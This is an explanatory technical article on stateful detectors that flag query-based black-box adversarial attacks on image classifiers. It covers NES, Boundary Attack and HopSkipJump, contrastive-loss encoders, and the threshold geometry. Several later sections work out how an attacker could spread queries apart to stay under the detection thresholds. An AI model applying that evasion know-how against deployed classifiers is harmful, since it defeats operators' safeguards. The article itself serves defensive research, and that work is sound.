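# Detecting that perturbed queries derive from a common source input

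## What it means to trace queries to one source

An image classifier offered as an online service takes a picture and returns a label. An attacker who wants the service to mislabel one picture can send thousands of slightly altered versions of it and learn from the returned labels which alterations matter. These versions resemble one another far more than ordinary queries do, so an operator who keeps past queries may be able to recognise them as part of one attack and stop it before it succeeds. Researchers have studied such detection since about 2019, mostly on image classifiers.

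Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, carried out such an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They took a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski", and set out to make a version that it would label "dog". Their program started with a photograph of a dog. It repeatedly moved the picture a little closer to the photograph of the skiers, then adjusted the pixels to raise the service's score for "dog" again. Each adjustment required new queries. The final picture looks like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. Against a research classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the same method took a median of 49,624 queries per picture.

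### Budgets, norms and access

The skiing photograph is the source input, the unaltered original, and each picture submitted along the way is a query. The end product is an adversarial example, an input that lies close to the source input but receives a different label. For a classifier f, a source input x with correct label y, and an adversarial example x′:

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed between the source input and the final adversarial example. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack, like the one on the skiers, must produce a label chosen in advance and usually takes more queries.

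The subscript p stands for the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Most of this research uses either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives the example of brightening a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.05 everywhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.05. The image has 3,072 values, so the ℓ2 distance is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77. The same brightening of a 224 × 224 image gives an ℓ2 distance of about 19.4, so an ℓ2 budget means little without the image size.

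Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, which may be labels with scores or labels alone. With ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and a random target label, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries when the classifier returned all its scores, and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) regard the label-only case as the realistic one because deployed systems rarely expose scores. Clarifai, the commercial image service they tested, did return some scores, but their attack didn't use them.

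### How an attack leaves a trace

An attacker without the model's weights has to query the model to find out which way to change the image, and the informative queries are close together. Chen, Carlini and Wagner divide label-only attacks into those that estimate a gradient and those that follow the decision boundary.

The gradient is the list of rates at which a score changes as each pixel value changes. Measuring it one value at a time would take 536,406 queries for a single 299 × 299 colour image, two for every value. The attack of Ilyas and colleagues, known as NES after the "natural evolution strategies" it borrows, changes all the pixels at once. It adds random noise to the whole picture, reads off the score, and averages the noise patterns, each weighted by the score it earned:

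estimated gradient ≈ (1/σn) · Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

Here x is the current picture, F is the score of the target label, δᵢ is a random noise pattern, σ sets the size of the noise and n is the number of queries. The patterns come in opposite pairs, δ and −δ, which makes the estimate steadier. The program then moves the picture a small step in the estimated direction, clips it to keep it within the budget, and starts again.

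The queries in each cluster are very close together. Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001, a fiftieth of the perturbation budget, and drew 50 queries for each estimate. A median attack with full scores takes about 230 batches of 50 nearly identical images. When the classifier returns only labels, the program approximates each score by counting how often the target label is still returned across 50 further noisy copies, so a batch grows to about 2,500 queries.

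Boundary-following attacks start from an input that already has the label the attacker wants and move towards the source input along the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible inputs where the label changes. In the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the starting picture need not resemble the source input. In each round, the attack takes a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the source input unchanged, then a short step towards the source input, and it keeps the new picture only if it still has the wanted label. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the label, the program shortens them. In one run, the source input was a tiger cat and the starting picture was a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat, but the model still labelled the picture "Dalmatian". Between adjustments, the step length is a fixed fraction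 of the remaining distance, so the queries get closer together as the picture nears the source input.

HopSkipJump, introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), combines the two ideas and needs only labels. Each round begins with a binary search between the current picture and the source input, halving the interval until the picture is almost on the boundary. The program then sends at least 100 randomly nudged copies of that picture and notes which keep the wanted label. It averages the nudges, counting those that kept the label as positive and those that lost it as negative, to get a direction leading away from the boundary. It steps in that direction, halving the step until the picture has the wanted label, and then starts the next round. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 images, untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries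 to one of the test models, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright remarked in passing that a platform might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud, and expected this to filter out attacks that waste queries. Their own attack wastes fewer, but the queries it sends are almost as similar to each other. The size of each perturbation is the remaining distance to the original image divided by the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

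Two more attacks do not estimate gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's scores. It changes one randomly placed square patch at a time and keeps the change if it brings the score closer to an error. *SurFree* (2020) uses only labels and tries random directions from a given picture to find the one along which the decision boundary is nearest. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) points out that both attacks still sample around a current picture. Their queries are therefore also close together.

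### The parts of a detector

Unlike a defence that examines each input on its own, a stateful detector can find this pattern because it stores past queries and compares each new one with them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) breaks the published designs down into a common set of parts placed in front of the classifier.

A feature extractor first converts each new query into a form that is easier to compare, such as a short vector of numbers or a set of hashes. A similarity rule then measures how far these features are from those in the query store, the record of earlier queries. The operator may keep a separate store for each account or one for all users. Some designs use only the distance to the nearest stored query. Others average the distances to several, as the first stateful detector, built by Chen, Carlini and Wagner,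 did with the nearest 50. The system also adds the new query to the store. If the distance falls below a threshold, τ, the system registers a collision, meaning that the query is too similar to earlier ones, and refuses to answer or closes the account. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual.

The operator has to set τ with honest users in mind, because raising it catches attack queries that lie further apart but also flags more benign queries that happen to look alike.

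### Measures of success

"Detection rate" can refer to two different quantities, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) distinguish in *Blacklight*. Their attack detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags before they succeed. Their attack query coverage is the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's results show that attack detection rate and coverage can differ widely. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average against their detector and set off 288 detections, so the attack detection rate must have been at or near 100%. Coverage was only about 2% (288 in 14,720) because the rule needs 50 stored queries before it can fire, and the system empties the store after each detection, so at most one query in 51 can raise a flag. The detector was firing about as often as it could, both here and against NES, where it made 6,377 detections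 in 325,200 queries. Li and colleagues, who tested the same detector, also put its coverage below 2%.

Whether 2% is enough depends on what happens after a detection. Both attacks eventually produced a working adversarial example every time. If each detection closes an account, the Boundary Attack uses up 288 accounts for one picture, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner treat this number as the real measure of their defence. An attacker who can open accounts very cheaply carries on from the last answer, so coverage is the measure that matters against them. Li and colleagues assume this kind of attacker.

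Any such result also needs a false positive rate, the share of benign queries that the detector wrongly flags, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger it if they arrived as queries in random order. At that rate, a service with a million benign queries a day would get a thousand daily false alarms. Real traffic would probably trigger more false alarms than shuffled, separate pictures do, because users may upload the same photograph twice.

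The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a working adversarial example within the query limit. It depends heavily on that limit and on ε. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright stopped at 25,000 queries per image, while Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to a million even when the attacker could see every score. Their success rates are therefore not comparable.

### From closeness to shared origin

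A detector measures only the distance between queries. We can only infer from this distance that two queries come from one source input and that someone is mounting an attack. Both inferences depend on attacks producing close queries and honest use rarely doing so.

Li and colleagues derive the first requirement from the perturbation budget. Since the final example must lie within ε of the source input, they conclude that the attacker has to submit at least two queries that are close together. This follows if the attacker submits the source input itself, which is the first query in their model of the attack. But an attacker who can see that a photograph shows skiers may not need to submit it to learn its label. Without that query, the budget no longer forces any two queries to be close. They are close because the attacks known so far search with batches of noisy copies and short steps, so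 the argument is an observation about those attacks.

Hooda and colleagues state the assumption these detectors make about honest use, which is that natural images are spread out enough to tell apart. This is plausible for unrelated photographs but much less so for successive frames of one video. The room it leaves for a threshold between honest and attack queries depends partly on how widely the attacker spreads the queries.

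A collision does not identify the source input. Early in the Boundary Attack, two colliding queries may both be variations on the Dalmatian, with little of the tiger cat in them yet. The operator learns that the queries are related and can refuse the next one without knowing which picture the attacker wants to disguise.

Some attacks don't send a sequence of related queries. An attacker can train a substitute model for the same task, construct the adversarial example on it offline with full white-box access, and submit only the finished image. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, so the image may also fool the target, and the store holds no similar queries to match it with. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their approach cannot, by definition, detect this kind of attack.

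The gap is more serious for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. In an earlier study that Ilyas and colleagues cite, only 18% of the targeted examples made on a group of substitute models worked against Clarifai. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on the same CIFAR-10 data as their target model, which favours the attacker. With ε = 0.05, their two untargeted methods succeeded 73.8% and 59.1% of the time, compared with 18.8% for a targeted one.

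They remedy this by combining the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made on several other models. This cut the three success rates to 14.4%, 16.4% and 1.0%, but raised the model's error on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

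## How small perturbations must be for distance to reveal a shared source

A distance threshold can link queries derived from the same source input only if those queries are closer together than unrelated ones. The perturbation budget ε limits how far a finished adversarial example can be from its source input. If every query were also within ε of the source, we could use simple geometry to find the largest ε at which a threshold is certain to work.

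### Conditions from the triangle inequality

The triangle inequality states that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Suppose that a and b are two altered copies of a source input x, each within ε of it. Then:

‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a − x‖ + ‖x − b‖ ≤ 2ε

The copies are 2ε apart only when they lie on exactly opposite sides of x. The inequality holds in any norm, as long as the budget and the detector use the same one.

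Suppose that unrelated benign inputs are always at least D apart. If D is greater than 2ε, a threshold between the two values separates every pair of copies from every pair of benign inputs. But a query store under attack also contains copies, and a copy that has moved ε towards an unrelated benign input may be only D − ε away from it. To keep this pair above a threshold of 2ε, D has to exceed 3ε.

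Telling two attacks apart requires an even larger distance between their source inputs. Suppose source inputs x and y are D apart, and each perturbed copy is within ε of its source. A copy of x and a copy of y can then be as close as D − 2ε, while two copies of the same source can be as far apart as 2ε. A single threshold therefore separates the two cases only if D − 2ε is greater than 2ε, so D must exceed 4ε.

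An operator who holds the clean source inputs needs less distance between sources. A perturbed copy of x lies within ε of x and at least D − ε from every other source, so matching each query to its nearest source identifies the correct one whenever D exceeds 2ε. This would suit an operator who checks uploads against a fixed catalogue of pictures, but not one with an ordinary query store, where nothing marks which query, if any, is the unaltered original.

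These conditions all guard against the worst case. When D is below 4ε, copies may still form obvious clusters, because few perturbations move an image directly toward another source. When D is below 2ε, the midpoint between two sources that close together lies within ε of both, so a query there could have come from either source, and no measurement of it could establish which.

### How far apart natural images are

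*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures a distance that can stand in for D. It proves that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and resistant to adversarial examples if images of different classes are at least twice the perturbation size apart. The classifier in the proof assigns each input to the nearest class, so the proof is the nearest-source argument with classes in place of sources.

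To check whether real images meet this condition, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image in four datasets to the closest training image with a different label. The last column gives the smallest of these distances.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | 4ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.212 |
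| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.180 |

All four datasets meet the 2ε condition, and all but SVHN meet the 4ε condition. Distances from test images to the training set were slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of ε = 0.031 makes 4ε equal to 0.124, well below the measured distance of 0.212. Chen, Carlini and Wagner allowed 0.05, which raises 4ε to 0.2, just under that distance. A budget above 0.106 would violate even the 2ε condition.

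These figures are too optimistic for a detector. They cover only pairs with different labels, but two similar photographs of the same frog can also cause a false alarm. Yang and colleagues also excluded a few images of kinds that an operator would have to handle if users uploaded them. They removed three of the 73,257 images in SVHN (two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image). They also removed three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

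Near-duplicates are common. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10, used its features to find the closest training image to each test image, and inspected the closest pairs by hand. About 3.3% of the test images had a duplicate in the training set or elsewhere in the test set. Most of these pairs came from the same camera shot, with the colours, position or scale changed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose and found about 8%.

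A user who is not attacking anything may submit two versions of the same photo. A detector that links them correctly identifies a shared source but wrongly treats the user as an attacker. A detector that compares pixels would not link every such pair, since shifting a picture sideways can change many pixel values at once.

ImageNet has the same problem. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that 831 ImageNet training images are exact duplicates of validation images with different labels, so the smallest distance between classes in the full dataset is zero. The dataset also contains bursts of photos of the same scene. For one validation image of two dogs playing, the ten nearest training images all showed the same two dogs.

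No positive D therefore holds for every pair of benign images, so an operator has to accept some false positives and set the threshold near the low end of the distances between benign images. Averaging the distance over several neighbours helps, because one near-duplicate hardly changes an average over 50. Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that the usable threshold at a fixed false positive rate rose steeply with the number of neighbours and levelled off at about 50. Averaging gives less protection to a user who uploads a whole photo shoot, since pictures of the same scene could make up most of the 50 neighbours.

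### A worked example on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in the ℓ∞ norm, so their results can't be carried over to a detector that uses the ℓ2 norm. Two images that differ in only one value, by 0.212, are also 0.212 apart in ℓ2, while a change of 0.05 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of 2.77. An ℓ2 detector needs its own measurement of how far apart benign images are.

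Chen, Carlini and Wagner's main detector compares learned features, but they also tested a version that compares pixels directly. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the pixel version's threshold for the average ℓ2 distance to the 50 nearest stored queries was 5.069. Several kinds of altered copy, all within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, can be compared with this threshold.

The most widely separated pair consists of one copy with every value changed by 0.05 and another with every value changed by the same amount in the opposite direction. They are 2 × 2.77, or 5.54, apart, which is just beyond the threshold. (This and the next figure ignore values that are already close to 0 or 1 and can't move the full amount.)

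An attacker could instead choose the direction of each change at random. Two such copies agree in about half of their values and differ by 0.1 in the other half, so the distance between them is:

√(1,536 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.92

This is well inside the threshold. The noisy samples that NES uses to estimate a gradient are far closer together. With σ = 0.001, two independent samples around the same picture are typically 0.001 × √(2 × 3,072), or about 0.08, apart. The threshold is about 65 times that distance.

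At ε = 0.05, the worst-case guarantee narrowly fails, but the distances between queries in an actual NES attack are far below the limit. At the more usual budget of 0.031, two perturbed copies of the same input are at most 3.44 apart, so the guarantee holds. Once the store held 50 copies of one source input, every further copy would be detected.

Attributing each copy to the right source input is much harder. Under the 4ε condition, a single ℓ2 threshold could attribute copies reliably at a budget of 0.05 only if unrelated images were more than 11.1 apart. The 5.069 threshold shows that some are closer, because one CIFAR-10 training image in a thousand has 50 neighbours at an average distance of less than half that 11.1.

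### Why attack queries lie so close together

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared the average ℓ2 distance between consecutive queries in three attacks with the average for 2,000 random pairs of benign images. The attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together. The usable margin is narrower than these ratios suggest, because false alarms come from the few benign images that are unusually close to each other. It is still wide enough to explain why simple thresholds catch unmodified attacks. Hooda and colleagues later used the average distance between natural images in a formal limit on the detection rate.

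The perturbation budget limits only the final example, so it doesn't explain this closeness. The Boundary Attack that ended with a picture of a tiger cat started from a picture of a Dalmatian, far outside any plausible budget. The label-only version of NES also starts from a picture with the target label. The 2ε limit therefore doesn't apply to the early queries of these attacks.

The queries stay close together because the attacker needs local information. The attacker compares the scores of nearby pictures to find out how the score changes at a given picture. Over a longer distance the rate of change varies, so the comparison becomes a poor guide to the next step.

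Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested how far an attacker could increase these distances. In label-only NES, they raised the maximum noise used to approximate each score from 0.001 to 0.064, and the attack still succeeded reasonably often with five million queries. The average distance between a picture and its 50 nearest samples grew about 70 times, from 0.032 to 2.32, but was still less than half the pixel threshold of 5.069. When they lengthened the steps of the Boundary Attack enough to avoid detection, the attack no longer converged.

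For the same reason, attacks can still be detected when the perturbation budget is larger. Li and colleagues raised the budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.05 to 0.2 and still detected every NES attack. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which take longer steps while they are far from the source input, began to evade detection at 0.15.

An attack can learn from queries that are far apart, but with at least one method it loses most of its power. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built an attack that sends 8,192 versions of a picture with heavy noise added, trains a substitute model on the returned labels, and then constructs the adversarial example offline. They chose the noise level so that the samples would on average lie beyond the detection threshold, which a real attacker would have to guess. The attack set off 82 detections, compared with 288 for the Boundary Attack, but it succeeded only 14% of the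 time. Its targeted version failed because random noise rarely produced the target label.

### Whether the budget rules out evasion

Li and colleagues go further and call the similarity of attack queries a "fundamental invariant" of black-box attacks. To evade their detector, Blacklight, an attacker would have to make each query sufficiently different from all earlier ones, which they argue is incompatible with the perturbation budget.

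The perturbation budget doesn't stop an attacker from sending intermediate queries more than ε from the source input. Even if every query stays within ε, two queries can be as much as 2ε apart. Whether distance reveals their shared source then depends on how many queries can stay far apart at the same time.

In high dimensions, the number of perturbed copies that can all be a given distance apart changes abruptly when that distance is about 1.41ε. By Pythagoras, two perturbations of ℓ2 length ε at right angles are √2 × ε apart. If every pair must be further apart than this by a fixed margin, only a limited number of copies will fit, however many pixels the image has, but if pairs may be slightly closer, the possible number grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. *Zeros of Rankin-Selberg L-functions at the edge of the critical strip* (2018), a number theory paper that uses the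 same geometry, states both results in terms of the angle between points on a sphere.

If every two perturbations must be at least a right angle apart, the maximum number of perturbed copies is twice the number of dimensions. *On Order and Rank of Graphs* (2012) restates this theorem of Rankin's. For a CIFAR-10 image, the maximum is 6,144 copies. One way to reach it is to raise or lower a single pixel value in each copy, always by the same amount. This is also the straightforward way to measure a gradient, with two queries for every value. A complete gradient measurement can therefore consist of queries that are all at least 1.41 times as far from each other as from the source input.

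Allowing perturbations to be slightly closer together leaves room for far more of them. Suppose an attacker draws 4.6 million perturbations of length ε, each of which changes every value by the same amount, up or down at random. In 3,072 dimensions, the probability that a given pair is less than 1.34ε apart is below one in 4.6 million. If the attacker discards one from each pair that is too close, more than two million should remain, which is many times more than most attacks need.

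The budget therefore doesn't force queries to be closer than about 1.4ε, and Li and colleagues' claim holds only if the detector links queries at that distance. For the pixel detector on CIFAR-10, it does. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, no perturbation has an ℓ2 length of more than 2.77, and 1.41 times that is 3.92, which is below the threshold of 5.069. The attacker can keep a few pairs further apart than 3.92, but cannot raise the average much. For any n points within a distance R of a common centre:

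average squared distance between pairs ≤ 2R² × n/(n − 1)

If the average distance from each copy after the fiftieth to its 50 nearest predecessors must exceed 5.069, this inequality allows at most 79 copies before a detection. The Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries at the same budget against Chen, Carlini and Wagner's learned-feature detector. The pixel detector would therefore almost certainly catch an attacker who stayed within the budget throughout, provided that all the queries went into one store and the operator didn't empty it.

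A modest increase in the budget removes this protection. Above an ε of about 0.065, copies with random changes are typically further apart than 5.069. At an ε of 0.1 they are 7.84 apart, and the attacker can send practically any number of them without a collision, though the model's answers to them may be of little use for estimating a gradient.

Li and colleagues also use a budget of 0.05 for ℓ2 attacks, after dividing the distance by the size of the image. They presumably divide by the square root of the number of values, because dividing by all 3,072 would allow an ℓ2 change of 154, more than the 55 that separates a completely black image from a completely white one. If so, their ℓ2 budget is also 2.77 on CIFAR-10. But Blacklight compares hashes of short runs of pixels instead of distances, so distance alone doesn't determine whether it would link copies that are 3.92 apart.

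The Blacklight paper tests evasion with a simulated attacker who knows every setting of the defense except the secret value mixed into its hashes. For each new query, the attacker makes the smallest change that keeps the overlap with earlier queries below a chosen limit. The accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries when the attacker allowed no shared hashes, and after 533 queries when the attacker allowed as many as Blacklight tolerates.

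Li and colleagues conclude that such evasion is impractical, but they tested only one way of choosing the changes, and another might use the available space better. The second figure is also not far below the number of queries a complete attack needs. Of the two attacks they tried this with, HopSkipJump needed a median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10, and ECO, a score-based attack, needed 760.

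## Comparing queries by pixel distance and learned features

Pixel distance reliably links altered copies of an image if the attacker only changes pixel values by small amounts, but it is much less reliable if the attacker moves the image's contents.

### The weakness of pixel distance

The ℓ2 distance compares each pixel value with the value at the same position in the other image. If one image is a copy of the other shifted one pixel to the right, each pixel is compared with its former neighbour. These values hardly differ in a clear sky, but they can differ completely along an edge between light and dark. In a 32 × 32 picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift lines up every black stripe with a white one. The distance is then about 55, as large as between an all-black and an all-white image, although a person would see the same stripes.

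Ordinary photographs change less, but still a lot. Chen, Carlini and Wagner shifted CIFAR-10 images by random amounts of up to 0.45 pixels in each direction, which produced an average ℓ2 change of 2.32. An attacker would have to add 0.042 to every value to change an image that much by brightening it, which is most of a budget of 0.05. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) gives the one-pixel shift as the classic invisible change that makes pixel distance increase sharply, and also lists small rotations and slight blur.

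Pixel distance also produces the opposite error. *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) reproduces an example in which an ImageNet photograph is closer in ℓ2 distance to an unrelated picture than to an altered copy of itself. Any distance threshold loose enough to link that copy to the original would also link the unrelated picture. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) attributes part of the problem to these norms giving every pixel the same weight, although the pixels that form edges matter more to a viewer.

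A detector that compares pixels also has to store every image in full. An uncompressed 224 × 224 colour image takes up about 150 kilobytes, while a feature vector of 256 two-byte numbers takes up 512 bytes, whatever the size of the image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also consider it a privacy risk to keep users' pictures for longer than necessary.

### How Stateful Detection works

Their detector, Stateful Detection, therefore compares vectors that a neural network, the similarity encoder, computes from the images. It keeps a separate store for each account and handles each new query in four steps:

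1. The encoder turns the image into a vector of 256 numbers.
2. If the store holds fewer than 50 vectors, the system adds the new one and the classifier answers.
3. Otherwise, the system measures the ℓ2 distance from the new vector to every stored vector, averages the 50 smallest distances, and adds the new vector to the store.
4. If the average is below the threshold, the system flags the query and empties the store. If not, the classifier answers.

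The operator can close a flagged account immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query set off the detector.

The threshold allows a false positive rate of 0.1% on the training images. One way to find it is implemented in Huawei's version of the detector, published in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.black.similarity_detector*. The program calculates each training image's average distance to its nearest neighbours in the whole training set, sorts these averages, and picks the value with 0.1% of them below it. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 50 of the averages fall below the threshold.

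This calculation compares each image with the entire training set, so the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to a store of about 50,000 varied pictures. A user with a few hundred equally varied pictures in the store would set off fewer false alarms, since nearest neighbours are usually further away in a small collection. The Huawei code also counts each training image as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. With 50 neighbours, this makes the threshold at least 2% lower than it should be.

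Feng and colleagues, who later attacked the detector in its original configuration, give its threshold as 1.44. This isn't comparable with the pixel detector's 5.069, because the scale of distances between encodings depends on how the encoder was trained.

### Training the encoder

The training method comes from *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun, 2006). They wanted a function that places similar inputs close together without relying on a meaningful distance between the inputs themselves, and that works on new inputs. A detector needs both properties because it is meant to avoid relying on pixel distance and because most queries are pictures that were not in its training data.

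Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a quantity called the contrastive loss. Each calculation uses a positive pair, xᵢ and xₚ, which should look alike, and a negative pair, xⱼ and xₙ, which should not. With e for the encoding of each image, Chen, Carlini and Wagner's version is:

L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

The first term is the squared distance between the encodings of the positive pair. It would be useless on its own, because the encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same encoding.

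The second term penalises a negative pair whose encodings are closer than the margin, m. The best results came with m = √10, or about 3.16. A negative pair at a distance of 2 then adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss, and a pair beyond 3.16 adds nothing. The tutorial *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022) explains that dissimilar points only need to be at least a margin apart. Without the margin, training could keep lowering the loss indefinitely by moving unrelated images further apart, regardless of the distances between positive pairs.

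The detection threshold of 1.44 is less than half the margin used in the training loss. One training image in a thousand has 50 neighbours at an average distance below 1.44, so training doesn't separate all unrelated images by the full margin.

The form of the second term may contribute to this. The 2006 paper squares the difference between the margin and the distance, (m − d)², whereas the first version of *ContrastiveLoss* in Caffe, a machine-learning framework from Berkeley, subtracted the squared distance from the margin, according to a comment in its code. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's formula also subtracts the squared distance. The 2006 form pushes a negative pair apart most strongly when the two encodings coincide, but in theirs the push is proportional to the distance and falls to zero as the encodings meet, so training is slow to separate the unrelated images most likely to cause false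 alarms.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner make positive pairs by drawing 32 training images at a time, choosing one of eight alterations at random, and pairing each image with its altered copy. A negative pair is two different training images, so nobody has to judge which images look alike.

| Alteration | Range used in training |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Up to 0.064 either way, separately for each value |
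| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 0.095 |
| Shift | Up to 0.45 pixel horizontally and vertically |
| Rotation | Up to 3.2 degrees either way |
| Scaling of pixel values | All values multiplied by 0.83 to 1.17 |
| Crop and resize | Up to 4% cut from each edge |
| Brightness | Up to 0.09 either way, the same for all values |
| Contrast | Multiplied by 0.55 to 1 |

They report choosing the ranges so that every alteration changes an image by an average ℓ2 distance of 2.32, but the listed Gaussian noise would change a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.3.

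To build the encoder, Chen, Carlini and Wagner first trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 images, reaching 76% accuracy. They then replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers and continued training on the pairs. They kept the network simple and thought a more complex one might do better.

### The number of neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner chose k = 50 neighbours because the usable threshold levels off at about that number. A larger k would require more computation for each comparison and delay the first possible detection, since an attack that finishes within k queries on one account goes unnoticed.

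The limit of one detection in 51 queries also follows from this choice. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, give the general rule for Q queries:

number of detections ≤ ⌊Q / (k + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With k = 3 and ten queries, the detector can fire at the fourth query and again at the eighth, so it makes at most two detections.

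Huawei's code sets k to 1,000 by default, so the attacker can make 1,000 queries before the first test. Untargeted HopSkipJump can come close to a CIFAR-10 source input within that many queries.

### Results on unmodified attacks

Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested the detector with the standard versions of label-only NES and the Boundary Attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy. Each attack had to perturb a randomly chosen image, within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, so that the classifier gave it a randomly chosen wrong label. After every detection, the attack continued as if from a new account until it succeeded.

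| Attack | Average queries | Average detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51.0 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 51.1 |

The last column, which is the second divided by the third, matches the limit almost exactly. For the Boundary Attack, 288 detections account for 14,688 queries, and the remaining 32 queries are too few to trigger another detection. The figures are averages over many runs, so an occasional miss is possible, but misses must have been rare.

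Because the detector was firing at its maximum rate, the number of detections depended only on the number of queries. NES triggered 22 times as many detections as the Boundary Attack because it sent 22 times as many queries. With the settings in this test, each NES gradient estimate took 200 queries (50 copies of each of four noisy versions), so an average attack made about 1,600 estimates.

A pixel detector would also have caught the NES queries, which lie far inside its threshold, so the test doesn't show that the encoder was necessary. The encoder does better when attackers disguise their queries with larger image transformations.

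### What the encoder recognises as the same source

The loss trains the encoder to match only pictures that differ by one of the eight alterations, within the ranges in the table. This training does not cover mirror images, shifts of five pixels or captions across the picture. It also does not cover combinations of two alterations, because each positive pair has only one. The encoder may still match some of these pictures, since it was first trained as a classifier and mirroring a picture of a frog, for example, does not change its class.

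Experiments with LPIPS, a widely used learned measure of image similarity, show that such measures can match human judgement in only a narrow range of cases. LPIPS compares the internal activations of an image network, and its designers calibrated it on people's judgements of which of two pictures looks more like a third. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) gives examples in which shifting the pictures by one pixel reverses which one LPIPS rates as closer to the third, though viewers' choice stays the same. Kettunen and colleagues constructed pairs of images that look completely different but that LPIPS rates as similar, and pairs that look almost the same but that it rates as very different.

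Chen, Carlini and Wagner's encoder is a different network from LPIPS and, unlike LPIPS, was trained specifically to ignore shifts. But the largest shift in its training was less than half a pixel. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest that Kettunen and colleagues' own measure, which compares the images under many random transformations, could improve their detector.

The choice of positive pairs also determines what kind of similarity a match indicates. Zheng and colleagues used the detector against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker looks for a frame of pixels that makes a classifier do a different task. For example, a frame placed around photographs of skin lesions makes an ImageNet classifier sort them by type of lesion. Each positive pair was two ImageNet photographs of the same class, so the encoder learned to treat pictures of two different goldfish as similar. Its accuracy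 was only about 63% on images held back from training.

The detector still worked well against this attack. In one run, the attacker prepared the frame on a substitute model and refined it with 4,680 queries, and the detector fired 78 times, or 85% of the possible maximum. The query count equals six for each of 780 skin images. If each image was queried six times, the 50 nearest neighbours of any flagged query must have come from at least nine different photographs. The detector linked pictures that shared a frame and a subject, which helps stop this attack but gives little evidence of whether two queries come from one source input.

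Li and colleagues argue that Stateful Detection had been confined to small datasets such as CIFAR-10 because encoders are hard to train. An encoder for larger images is clearly possible, since Zheng and colleagues used one on ImageNet. Their accuracy was low, however, and they haven't shown that the encoder can separate altered copies of a picture from other pictures of the same kind of thing, because it wasn't trained to do so.

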